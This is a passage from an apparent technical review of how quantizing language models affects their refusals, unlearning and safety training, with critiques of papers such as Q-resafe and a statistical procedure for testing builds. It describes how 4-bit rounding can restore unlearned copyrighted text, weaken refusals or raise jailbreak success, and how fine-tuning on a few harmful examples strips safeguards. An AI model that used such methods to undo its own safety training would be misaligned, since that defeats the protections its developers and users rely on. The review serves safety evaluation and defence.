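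The refusal direction can survive quantization while the model's position along it changes. Kaya measured this position just before the model started to generate. In the prefill test, 4-bit rounding moved Qwen2.5-3B 0.80 units away from refusal. Halving the rounding error moved it 0.36 units away, doubling the error moved it 2.16 units away, and reversing the error moved it slightly towards refusal. But a shift did not always come with more harmful behavior. MXFP4 moved the model 0.61 units and one Gaussian error moved it 0.66, and neither made it clearly more harmful. On the jailbreak prompts, the default 4-bit copy moved 1.42 units, and its compliance did not rise.

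Across 15 builds of Qwen, the correlation between a model's position along the refusal direction and its harmful replies had the expected sign but was not significant. Across 14 builds of Llama, it was barely significant, and the double-size error, which had the largest effect on behaviour, moved the model in the opposite direction from the one expected. Position therefore probably explains some of the change in refusal, but it isn't enough to identify an unsafe build.

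Kadadekar also labelled as safety-associated the 5% of neurons in each tested layer that reacted most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. These neurons had 1.39 times as much quantization error as the others, but the imbalance was just as present in builds that kept their refusals as in those that lost them. Changes in the model's uncertainty about its first token did not separate the two groups either. With only 11 quantized builds, however, the study could have missed a weak or moderate relationship.

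*Silent Alarm* measured whether models still recognise harmful prompts after rounding. Before the model writes anything, the method estimates which words each layer would produce and counts those on a safety-related list, such as words for risk and illegality. The score is the chance that a random harmful prompt yields more of these words than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means no recognition and 1 means perfect separation.

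INT8 changed the recognition score by at most 0.011 across six models. With 4-bit NF4 weights, the score fell from 0.895 to 0.854 in Qwen3-1.7B but hardly changed in Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The paper concludes that quantization is dangerous mainly because it makes models internally readier to comply with harmful prompts, which it measured with a second list of words. Its own behavioural test doesn't support this, since none of the six models gave a larger share of harmful replies at 4 bits than at 16. In Qwen3-1.7B, where recognition fell most, the share fell from 20.4% to 18.8%. Like the refusal direction and the neurons, this internal measure can change without a matching change in behaviour.

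### How rounding can erase a small update

The remaining explanation is that rounding may erase some of the changes made in safety training. Developers make a chat model by training a base model on a huge amount of text and then adjusting its weights slightly to make it helpful and safe. If an adjustment is smaller than the gap between two adjacent 4-bit levels, the old and new weights may round to the same value.

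Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.35 and safety training lowers another weight in it from 0.113 to 0.109. The table assumes symmetric levels, as in the earlier calculation of rounding error.

| Format | Gap between levels near this weight | 0.113 becomes | 0.109 becomes | Chance that a change of 0.004 alters the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 0.0028 | 0.1130 | 0.1102 | 100% |
| FP8 E4M3 | 0.0125 | 0.1125 | 0.1125 | 32% |
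| INT4 | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 8% |
| INT3 | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.117 | 3% |

INT8 preserves a change in this weight, while INT4 removes it completely. FP8 also removes it here, because its levels near this value are more than four times as far apart as INT8's. 8-bit formats can therefore differ in how well they preserve small updates.

When an update is spread over many weights, rounding replaces many small changes with a few large ones. The last column assumes that weights are equally likely to fall anywhere between two levels. At INT4, 92% of the weights then lose their change of 0.004, while the other 8% are close enough to a boundary to cross it and change by a full 0.05. The average change is 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.004, the same as before rounding.

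*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) uses a measure that makes this visible:

surviving share = ⟨d_Q, d⟩ / ⟨d, d⟩

Here *d* is the update, *d_Q* is the difference between the two models after both are quantized, and the brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. In the INT4 example, the surviving share averages 1, so quantization preserves the update on average. But the cosine similarity between *d_Q* and *d* is only √0.08, or about 0.28, because the few large jumps add a lot of noise. Whether the effects of the training survive depends on how well the model tolerates that noise.

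### When FP8 undoes fine-tuning

The averaging argument fails if the original weights sit exactly on the quantization levels, because every update smaller than half the gap between levels then rounds back to where it started. *DAQ* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates erasure with such a case, in which fine-tuning raises a weight from 5.0 to 5.3 and rounding to a whole number returns it to 5. If the weight had started at 5.3 and risen to 5.6, rounding would have given 5 and 6, and the update would have grown from 0.3 to 1.

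Their experiment may share this feature. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3, a very large open model, to talk in a distinctive style, and scored that style from 0 to 2.

| Version | Style | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning, 16 bits | 0.215 | 1.501 |
| Fine-tuned, 16 bits | 1.709 | 1.438 |
| Fine-tuned, FP8, one scale per block | 1.081 | 1.491 |
| Fine-tuned, FP8, one scale per channel | 1.323 | 1.501 |
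| Fine-tuned, FP8, scales chosen for the smallest error | 0.260 | 1.571 |

Ordinary FP8 rounding removed a quarter to two fifths of the style-score gain from fine-tuning, while general ability held steady. Choosing scales that brought the rounded weights as close as possible to the fine-tuned weights removed nearly all of that gain in the worst case (last row).

DeepSeek published these weights in FP8, and Yu and colleagues converted them to 16 bits before fine-tuning. The original weights may therefore have started on FP8 levels, and the search for the smallest error may have found the same levels and rounded most weights back to them. If so, the experiment is a strong warning that quantization can erase fine-tuning in a model released in a low-bit format, but weaker evidence that FP8 erases fine-tuning in general.

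### Unlearned text that comes back

The best-known evidence of erasure comes from unlearning, which trains a model to forget particular text without retraining it from scratch. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) took a model trained on the Harry Potter novels, applied several unlearning methods and then rounded the resulting weights to the nearest level. The table shows how closely each model's continuations matched passages from the novels, where 100 is a perfect match.

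| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Gradient ascent + retained text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| NPO + KL | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| NPO + retained text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

Gradient ascent raises the model's error on the unwanted text, and negative preference optimization (NPO) trains the model to treat that text as a bad reply. The additions protect other knowledge, either by keeping the model's predictions close to the original's (KL) or by training on text it should retain. All four unlearned models still seemed to have forgotten the novels at 8 bits, but three of them reproduced much of the text again at 4 bits. The model trained without the novels did not, so rounding restored memorized text rather than just inflating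 the score.

Across the unlearning methods that protect other knowledge, 4-bit rounding raised the share of unwanted knowledge that remained from 21% to 83%. GPTQ and AWQ gave almost the same results as plain rounding. The 4-bit models also recovered knowledge that unlearning had damaged by accident. For gradient ascent with KL, the score on text the model was meant to retain rose from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the original model's 50.5 at 4 bits. Rounding rarely improves a model, so this strongly suggests that it undid most of the unlearning.

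Zhang and colleagues argue that unlearning uses very low learning rates to protect the rest of the model, so the weights hardly change and the unlearned model rounds to nearly the same codes as the original. They say a weight must change by more than a full step to round differently, but that is too strict, since a small change is enough for a weight near a rounding boundary. Their remedy still fits the general idea. When they used a much higher learning rate on selected parts of the model, the 4-bit version of gradient ascent with KL scored 16.4 on the novels, about the same as the 16-bit version.

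Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, offer a different explanation. They argue that forgetting holds only in a narrow region around the unlearned weights, and that rounding pushes the model out of it. In their measurements, small changes to the weights affected forgetting much more than retained knowledge. The averaging argument above favours this view, because an update can survive on average and still be small compared with the rounding noise. Adding random noise of the same size as the rounding error to an unlearned model would help to separate the two explanations, because if the forgotten text came back, identical codes could not be the cause.

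Wang and colleagues report that 4-bit rounding raised the remaining knowledge of a set of news articles from 13% to 54%. Their baseline scores are identical to those of Zhang and colleagues, so this result isn't an independent confirmation.

### Later tests of unlearning

Later studies found that recovery depends heavily on the unlearning method. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) compared several methods on the same benchmark. Rounding to 4 bits raised a measure of remembered text by 71.3 points with SimNPO but lowered all four measures with RMU.

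Rounding seems to undo little of the unlearning done by several newer methods. *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection* (2025) repeated the test on a method that redirects a model's activations. Rounding to 8 bits had no effect. Rounding to 4 bits brought back a little of what Llama-2-7B had unlearned and nothing in Gemma-7B, and it made Qwen2-7B forget more. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at either bit-width, and in *RepSelect* (2026) the recovery was at most 0.1 points. All three papers were promoting the method they tested, but all three found that rounding doesn't automatically restore what a model has unlearned.

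Two remedies make the changes to the weights harder to round away. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) freezes the original weights and concentrates the unlearning in a small set of added weights, and reports better results at 4 bits than with ordinary training. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) forces each changed weight to move by about the gap between neighboring NF4 values, and rounding did not weaken the unlearning in its models.

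The effect of rounding also depends on how the model is assembled. In *DurableUn* (2026), unlearning stored in a separate set of added weights survived at INT8 but failed at INT4. Merging those weights into the model before rounding it to NF4 produced different behavior. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) rounded 150 unlearned models to NF4 and found that some recovered knowledge they had been trained to forget, while others lost more of it.

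### Does the argument extend to refusal training?

*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) treats lost refusals and the return of unlearned knowledge as one problem. It claims that rounding can silently erase the guardrails added by reinforcement learning from human feedback, and cites the 83% figure for unlearning as part of its evidence.

The relative sizes of the training updates and the rounding error make this plausible. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) measured how far two late stages of training, preference optimization and reinforcement learning, moved the weights of the open model OLMo. Each update was less than 0.5% of the size of the weights, while the rounding error in Kaya's 4-bit builds was about 9%, or roughly 19 times as large. By the arithmetic above, such an update would change the 4-bit codes of at most about 1.5%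 of the weights.

But most 4-bit chat models refuse about as often as their originals. If rounding erased every update that small, these models would routinely lose the effects of their late training. This comparison is indirect, because OLMo isn't one of the audited models and other models may learn to refuse in earlier stages with larger updates. Still, it suggests that refusal training usually survives as the averaging argument predicts, in the form of a few large changes that together push the model in the same direction.

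Erasure also doesn't explain two of the results. Kaya's 4-bit Llama refused more, but erasure should always move a model back towards its state before safety training and so make it refuse less. MXFP4 didn't change Qwen2.5-3B's refusals, while the more accurate default format weakened them, even though a format with larger errors should erase more.

*Silent Alarm* also covers the opposite case, an abliterated model, which had been edited to remove refusals. At 4 bits, the model's recognition of danger rose from 0.593 to about 0.68, and the paper suggests that rounding partly erased the edit. Rounding had little if any effect on behaviour. The share of harmful replies fell from 90.4% to 87.5%, a difference of nine replies out of 313, and the model still refused nothing.

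Erasure could still explain individual builds. If the rounding error in Qwen2.5-3B happened to point against its safety training, the error would weaken refusals, reversing it would strengthen them, and shuffling it would destroy the effect. Kaya found this pattern, so those experiments can't rule out erasure. Comparing the rounding error with the difference between Qwen's base and chat models would show whether the two are related.

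## What keeps a 4-bit model safe, and how should it be tested?

No remedy yet guarantees that a 4-bit model will refuse everything the original model refused. The most promising one retrains the quantized model to imitate the original's replies, which takes about 1.2 GPU-hours for a model with 7 billion weights. Others keep some weights at 16 bits or change how weights are rounded. Most of the evidence for each method comes from the paper that proposed it, so anyone releasing a 4-bit model still needs to compare its refusals with the original's, which usually takes several hundred prompts.

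### Retraining the quantized model

*Q-resafe* describes a repair for models that have already lost refusals:

1. Send each prompt to the original model and to the quantized copy. Label the original's reply as preferred and the copy's as rejected. Nobody has to judge which is better.
2. Score each weight by how much it matters to the replies, and select the weights with the highest scores.
3. Train the copy to favour the preferred replies, changing only the selected weights, and round the changes to the copy's own format.

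Each weight's score is its size times the size of its loss gradient. The score estimates how much the model's error on the replies would change if the weight were set to zero. The algorithm repeats the selection every 1,000 training steps.

The training method is direct preference optimization (DPO). For each reply, let R be the logarithm of its probability in the model being trained divided by its probability in the untrained copy. The loss is

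loss = −log S(β × (R_preferred − R_rejected)), with S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Both values of R start at zero, so the loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. It falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The constant β sets how strongly a given change in these likelihoods affects the loss.

The paper reports these attack success rates for three common formats:

| Format | Before the repair | After the repair | Fall (points) |
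|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 35.2% | 6.0% | 29.2 |
| NF4 | 23.9% | 5.5% | 18.4 |
| LLM.int8() | 19.2% | 5.2% | 14.0 |

The paper doesn't name the model in this test, but it gives baseline attack success rates for two unquantized models, 0.3% for Llama-2-7B and 9.2% for Gemma-7B. If the model was Llama, attacks still succeeded 17 to 20 times as often on the repaired builds as on the original, whereas if it was Gemma, they succeeded less often.

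Most of the benefit seems to come from the preference training rather than from choosing the right weights. The method selects 60% of the weights by default, which is too many to be a small safety-critical core. In a 4-bit Llama, training all the weights lowered attack success from 42.2% to 1.6% in 2.1 GPU-hours. Training 60% lowered it to 1.8% in 1.2 GPU-hours, and training 20% lowered it only to 13.9%. On a build made with QLoRA, ordinary DPO and the full method both reached 2.4%, but DPO took 3.8 GPU-hours instead of 1.2.

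The repaired 4-bit Llama takes up 3.5 GB, compared with 12.6 GB for the original, so the repair keeps the memory savings. It also didn't lower the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation.

However, rounding may not cause all the damage that the method repairs. *Q-resafe* measured attack success in Llama under six sampling settings, and the average was 24.6% for the original model, 34.6% for the 8-bit AWQ build and 36.4% for the 4-bit AWQ build. Typical rounding error is about 18 times smaller at 8 bits than at 4, so rounding can't easily explain why the 8-bit build did nearly as badly. A difference in software or prompts more likely caused most of the rise. The 19.2% for LLM.int8() also doesn't fit the results in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, where the same format raised attack success by at most 2.2 points in three models.

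### Keeping selected weights at 16 bits

Critical Weight Protection, the method in that second paper, needs no retraining. It estimates which weights matter most for safety and fairness, keeps those at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. The safety score of a weight is

safety score = I_safe − β × I_general

Here I is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weight, so small changes to a weight with a high I have a large effect on the loss. I_safe is computed on 128 AdvBench examples and I_general on 128 ordinary instructions. Subtracting the second term lowers the rank of weights that matter for every kind of prompt. The fairness score is computed the same way, except that its loss is the gap between the model's errors on a stereotyped sentence and on its counterpart. The method adds the safety and fairness scores and protects the weights with the highest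 totals.

The main experiments protect 60% of the weights by keeping them at 16 bits, and quantize the rest to 4 bits. The average is 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, which makes the model larger than an FP8 version even before counting the scales or a record of which weights were protected.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | AWQ | AWQ with protected weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight, without scales | 16 | 4 | 11.2 |
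| Attack success, Do-Not-Answer | 6.1% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Safe replies, English MultiJail | 83.3% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Safe replies, Korean MultiJail | 15.2% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Safe replies, Arabic MultiJail | 31.9% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Fairness in spotting toxic comments (Jigsaw, 0.5 is chance) | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.743 |

The gains in Korean and Arabic are too large for a method that is supposed to preserve the original model. Keeping weights unchanged should bring a build's score closer to the original's 15.2%, not raise it to 66.1%. The method must have changed the model's behaviour in some other way, perhaps by making it refuse more in those languages. AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions, showed no loss of general usefulness, but the paper didn't test whether the build refuses harmless requests in Korean or Arabic.

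The fairness results are weaker. On StereoSet, where 50 means no preference for stereotypes, the original Llama scored 49.8, the AWQ build 50.4 and the protected build 50.0, so there was almost nothing to repair. The largest apparent repair was in Gemma-7B, whose Jigsaw score fell from 0.487 to 0.412 with AWQ and recovered to 0.477 with protection. But even at 0.487, the original model couldn't tell toxic comments from harmless ones.

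For most users, an 8-bit build would be a simpler choice. The LLM.int8() version of Llama gave 83.1% safe replies in English, almost the same as the original, and used fewer bits than the protected build. A build that protects only 20% of the weights would be more competitive with the 8-bit version, at 6.4 bits. Its attack success rate on Do-Not-Answer was 4.8%, but its score on the multiple-choice test SafetyBench fell to 73.8%, compared with 75.9% for plain AWQ.

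This study also contains the closest thing to an independent check of Q-resafe. It reimplemented Q-resafe's weight scores and used them to choose which weights of Llama-3.1-8B to keep at 16 bits. With 60% of the weights protected, Q-resafe's scores gave a lower attack success rate than the study's own scores on Do-Not-Answer (3.8% versus 4.3%) but a higher one on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests (8.3% versus 7.3%). Plain AWQ had not raised attack success on either test, so the comparison can't show whether either method restores lost refusals. It also left out Q-resafe's preference training, which seems to be the most important part of the method.

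### Steering the rounding errors

Kaya's experiments suggest that two rounding errors of the same size can shift refusals in different directions. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* tries to choose a favourable rounding error. It builds on a method that rotates and rescales the values before rounding. Each rotation produces a different rounding error, so the software can adjust the rotations until the rounded model behaves as intended.

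Ordinarily, the aim is to match the chat model. This method also tries to keep the build away from the base model:

loss = KL(chat model, build) − α × KL(base model, build)

It calculates the first term over the 500 tokens that the chat model considers most likely, and the second over the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most. It needs the base model and 128 samples of Wikipedia text, but no harmful prompts. For Llama-2-7B, the process took 26 minutes on one A100 GPU, compared with 22 minutes for the method it builds on, and the quantized model runs no slower.

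With weights and activations both at 4 bits, the method raised Llama-3.1-8B's SafetyBench score from 57.5% to 60.1%. The original chat model scored 62.6% and the base model 50.3%. The method raised Qwen2-7B's score by only 0.3 points.

This is modest evidence for better refusals, since the abliterated Llama, which was modified to suppress refusals, scored as well on SafetyBench as the original. The paper compares actual attack success only for Qwen2-7B, where its method also performed better. The gain also depends on α. Llama scored 58.1% with α at 0.5, 60.1% at 0.75 and 59.0% at 1, and the main result uses the highest score. The paper leaves weight-only formats, which most people download, to future work.

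The loss also has a mathematical flaw. With α at 1 and all tokens included, it can be lower when the build exaggerates the chat model's differences from the base model than when it matches the chat model exactly, contrary to the paper's argument. Suppose the chat model gives two words probabilities of 90% and 10%, while the base model gives each 50%. A build that matches the chat model has a loss of −0.51, but one that gives the words 99% and 1% has a loss of −1.47. The loss keeps falling as the second probability approaches zero. In the paper's test with these settings, Llama's perplexity rose to 69,031. Restricting the loss to selected tokens kept it at 8.43.

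Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantization to restore the refusals a chat model loses when someone fine-tunes it for a new task. They first train a simple classifier for each layer of the original chat model to separate the activations of harmful and harmless prompts. When they quantize the fine-tuned model, they adjust the scales and clipping limits, aiming to keep its outputs on harmless prompts the same and to move the activations of harmful prompts clearly onto the harmful side of each classifier's boundary.

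Repairing a 7-billion-weight model took less than 40 minutes on one RTX 4090, a high-end consumer graphics card. When 5–20% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies to 40–51% of test requests before the repair and 8–11% after it. Exam accuracy fell by less than a point on average, but exam questions don't test whether the repaired model refuses too many harmless requests. The result shows that the person quantizing a model can greatly change its refusals without retraining the weights. However, these builds used 8-bit weights and activations, so it doesn't show that the method can offset 4-bit rounding error.

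The easiest remedy is to pick another build. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* treats Q5_K_M, a 5-bit k-quant, as the lowest format to consider by default. None of its six Q5_K_M builds failed the study's checks, while one of six failed at Q4_K_M, one of six at Q3_K_S and three of six at Q2_K. Extra bits don't guarantee safety, though, since Kaya's Qwen2.5-3B still became less safe with smaller groups at 5 bits per weight.

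### Models trained for 4-bit use

Quantization-aware training should in theory avoid the problem, because the model learns with its weights already rounded, but the result depends on the training data. If the developer uses only ordinary text, the model may stop refusing some harmful requests as it adapts to the rounding.

*Q-resafe* provides direct evidence of this. It tested LLM-QAT, which trains all the weights, and QLoRA, which trains only small added matrices. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B after quantization, with harmless conversations used as the training text. The original model's rate was 0.3%.

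| Method | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ (no training) | 10.5% | 17.4% | 29.5% | 38.6% |
| QLoRA | 41.7% | 42.3% | 67.3% | 82.0% |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1% | 16.9% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
| Q-resafe | 1.6% | 1.8% | 5.9% | 12.4% |

For both trained methods, most of the loss was already present at 8 bits, where rounding error is small. Going from 8 to 4 bits added only 1.8 points for LLM-QAT and 0.6 for QLoRA, so the training is a more likely cause than the rounding. A 16-bit model trained on the same conversations would have shown whether this is right, but the paper doesn't report one.

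It does report such a control for harmful training text. Training on ten harmful examples raised the unquantized Llama's attack success rate to 50.0%. The same examples raised it to 71.2% for 4-bit LLM-QAT and 85.3% for 4-bit QLoRA. Anyone using a quantization method that involves training should therefore check the training text.

These are also rare measurements of attack success with 3-bit weights. Going from 4 to 3 bits raised the attack success rate by 8.5 to 25.0 points for the three unrepaired methods in the table, but by only 4.1 for Q-resafe. The repaired 3-bit version had a lower rate than any unrepaired 8-bit version. This suggests that preference training can make up for much of the extra damage at 3 bits, at least in one older model.

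Some developers now release their models in 4-bit form, including OpenAI's gpt-oss models in MXFP4 and some of Moonshot AI's Kimi models in INT4. The documentation for these models should state whether the developer ran its safety tests on the released weights or on an earlier 16-bit version. Even results from the released weights apply only to those weights. If someone converts them to another 4-bit format, the new rounding can change the model's refusals again.

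### A test for one build

A release check should compare the build with its own original. The following procedure avoids most of the errors found in the audits:

1. Run the original, the 4-bit build and an 8-bit build in the same program, with the same prompts, chat format and KV-cache format.
2. Test at temperature 0, then draw several replies per prompt at the temperature that users will get.
3. Label each reply as a refusal, harmful help, something harmless or incoherent text.
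4. Count the verdicts that changed in each direction. Report the total (flips) and the difference (net shift).
5. Repeat the comparison with harmless requests, including some that sound dangerous.
6. Ask people to label a sample of replies without knowing which model wrote them.

The tester should decide in advance how large a shift would block the release. Otherwise it is tempting to explain away a bad result.

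If the 8-bit build's refusal rate shifts about as much as the 4-bit build's, the tester should look for a difference in software or prompts before attributing the shift to 4-bit rounding. The AWQ results in *Q-resafe* show this pattern.

Safety results depend on how replies are sampled, and testing only one reply per prompt can miss a weakness. The unquantized Llama-2-7B had an attack success rate of 0.3% in the standard test, but 18–30% when researchers varied the sampling settings. Testers should use the same settings and the same number of replies per prompt for the original model and the quantized build. A useful report gives both the average rate of harmful replies and the share of prompts that produced at least one.

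The prompts should also cover the languages that users speak. In the Critical Weight Protection study, FP8 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's share of safe replies by 1.0 points in English, 0.6 in Korean and 1.5 in Arabic. 4-bit GPTQ lowered it by 4.6, 8.4 and 16.5 points. Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.1, 6.8 and 9.1 points with GPTQ in the same languages, so an English-only test would have missed nearly all of the change. Some of these losses may come from invalid replies rather than harmful ones. The GPTQ version of Llama may also be faulty, since its SafetyBench score fell from 76.5% to 34.7%.

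### How many prompts?

The standard error of the net shift, √(f/n), also gives the number of prompts *n* that a test needs when a share *f* of the verdicts change. To detect a true shift *d* reliably, *d* should be about 2.8 standard errors. Of this, 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and another 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the shift. Solving for *n* gives

n = f × (2.8 / d)²

At the 18% flip rate of two of Kaya's 4-bit models, detecting a 5-point shift takes 0.18 × (2.8 / 0.05)² = 564 prompts.

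| Share of verdicts that change | Prompts to detect a 5-point shift | Prompts to detect a 3-point shift |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 314 | 871 |
| 18% | 564 | 1,568 |
| 30% | 941 | 2,613 |

Near-duplicate prompts add less information than the formula assumes, so a set with many of them needs to be larger. Sampling more replies to the same prompts helps less than adding new prompts, because replies to one prompt tend to be similar. The 250 safe prompts in XSTest are enough to detect a 5-point change in over-refusal only if no more than about 8% of the verdicts change.

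Using the same prompts for both models saves a lot of work. If the tester gave each model a different random set of prompts, detecting a rise in harmful replies from 18% to 23% would take about 1,020 prompts per model.

To test whether a shift is real, the tester needs only the verdicts that changed. In Kaya's test of Qwen2.5-3B, 101 verdicts changed, and 68 of them became harmful. If changes in both directions were equally likely, we would expect 50.5 to become harmful, with a standard deviation of 5. The observed 68 is 3.5 standard deviations higher, so chance is a poor explanation.

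A test that finds no shift doesn't show that the build is safe. If 18% of 564 prompts flip, the 95% margin of error is 3.5 points. With a measured rise in harmful replies of 1 point, the true rise could be up to 4.5 points, so the tester can rule out a rise of 5. With a measured rise of 2 points, the true rise could be up to 5.5, so the test is inconclusive.

The judge's errors can be larger than the shift being measured. Kadadekar's two language-model judges disagreed on 8.9% of replies in the refusal test and 13.9% in the jailbreak test, mostly over harmful answers wrapped in disclaimers. If 18% of verdicts flip in a test of 564 prompts, people would need to label about 100 pairs of replies to check every flip. They should also label a random sample of the pairs whose verdict stayed the same, because the judge may have missed some changes.

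### The refusal-template index

A cheaper screen would help someone with dozens of builds to decide which to test first. Kadadekar noticed that models which refuse less also tend to word their remaining refusals less consistently. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) measures this with four features:

- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals
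- how evenly the refusals are spread across those openings (their entropy)
- the average length of a refusal

For each build, the index measures how much each of the four features differs from the original and scales that difference from 0 to 1 across all the builds in the study. It then adds the four values, giving more weight to features that correlate more strongly with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk, and a score of 0.40 or above counts as high risk.

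The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B, which lost the most refusals, scored 0.43. The share of its refusals that began with the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points, and its average refusal grew by 68 tokens.

The index rated 23 of the 45 quantized builds low-risk and flagged the other 22. The flagged builds included all ten dangerous ones, which were the nine "hidden dangers" described earlier and one borderline case, the Q2_K build of Mistral-7B.

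This result doesn't yet validate the index, because Kadadekar used the same 45 builds to set its weights, scaling and cutoffs. As a partial check, Kadadekar left out one build at a time, recalculated the weights and scaling from the other 44, and scored the missing build. The index again flagged all ten. But the features and cutoffs, which were chosen with knowledge of all 45 builds, stayed the same. Other builds of the same model also stayed in the data. For example, when the GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B was left out, the very similar AWQ build was still included.

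Ten successes is also a small sample. A screen that catches only three quarters of dangerous builds would catch all ten about 6% of the time if the builds were independent. These ten may not be, since they come from five models.

A much simpler rule does almost as well on the same data. Flagging every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K build would also catch all ten, and would flag 23 builds instead of 22, so the index saved one safety test compared with going by the format's name. This rule also relies on hindsight, but its result shows that the index's perfect score proves little.

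The study also compares the index with single measurements. The change in the number of different openings caught nine of the ten dangerous builds, and the change in the refusal rate caught eight. The second figure is puzzling because a fall of at least 10 points in refusals is part of the definition of a dangerous build. Flagging the largest falls should catch all ten unless many other builds changed just as much, so the screen may have used a different measure of refusal. Computing the index requires replies to harmful prompts, so a tester can also count the refusals in those replies.

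Kadadekar presents the index as a way to decide which builds to test first and warns against treating a low score as proof of safety. Kadadekar also recommends recalibrating the index for a different judge, for models with more than 13 billion weights, and for prompts in other languages or with several turns. Kadadekar looked for outside data to test the index on but found no public set of full refusals from compressed copies of one model. When Kadadekar tried it on transcripts from two different models, one of them had refused nothing, so the formula returned 0.0. That score would normally mean low risk, but Kadadekar classed the result as insufficient data. A proper validation would fix the index's weights and cutoffs first, apply them to builds of new models, and count how many dangerous builds the index misses.
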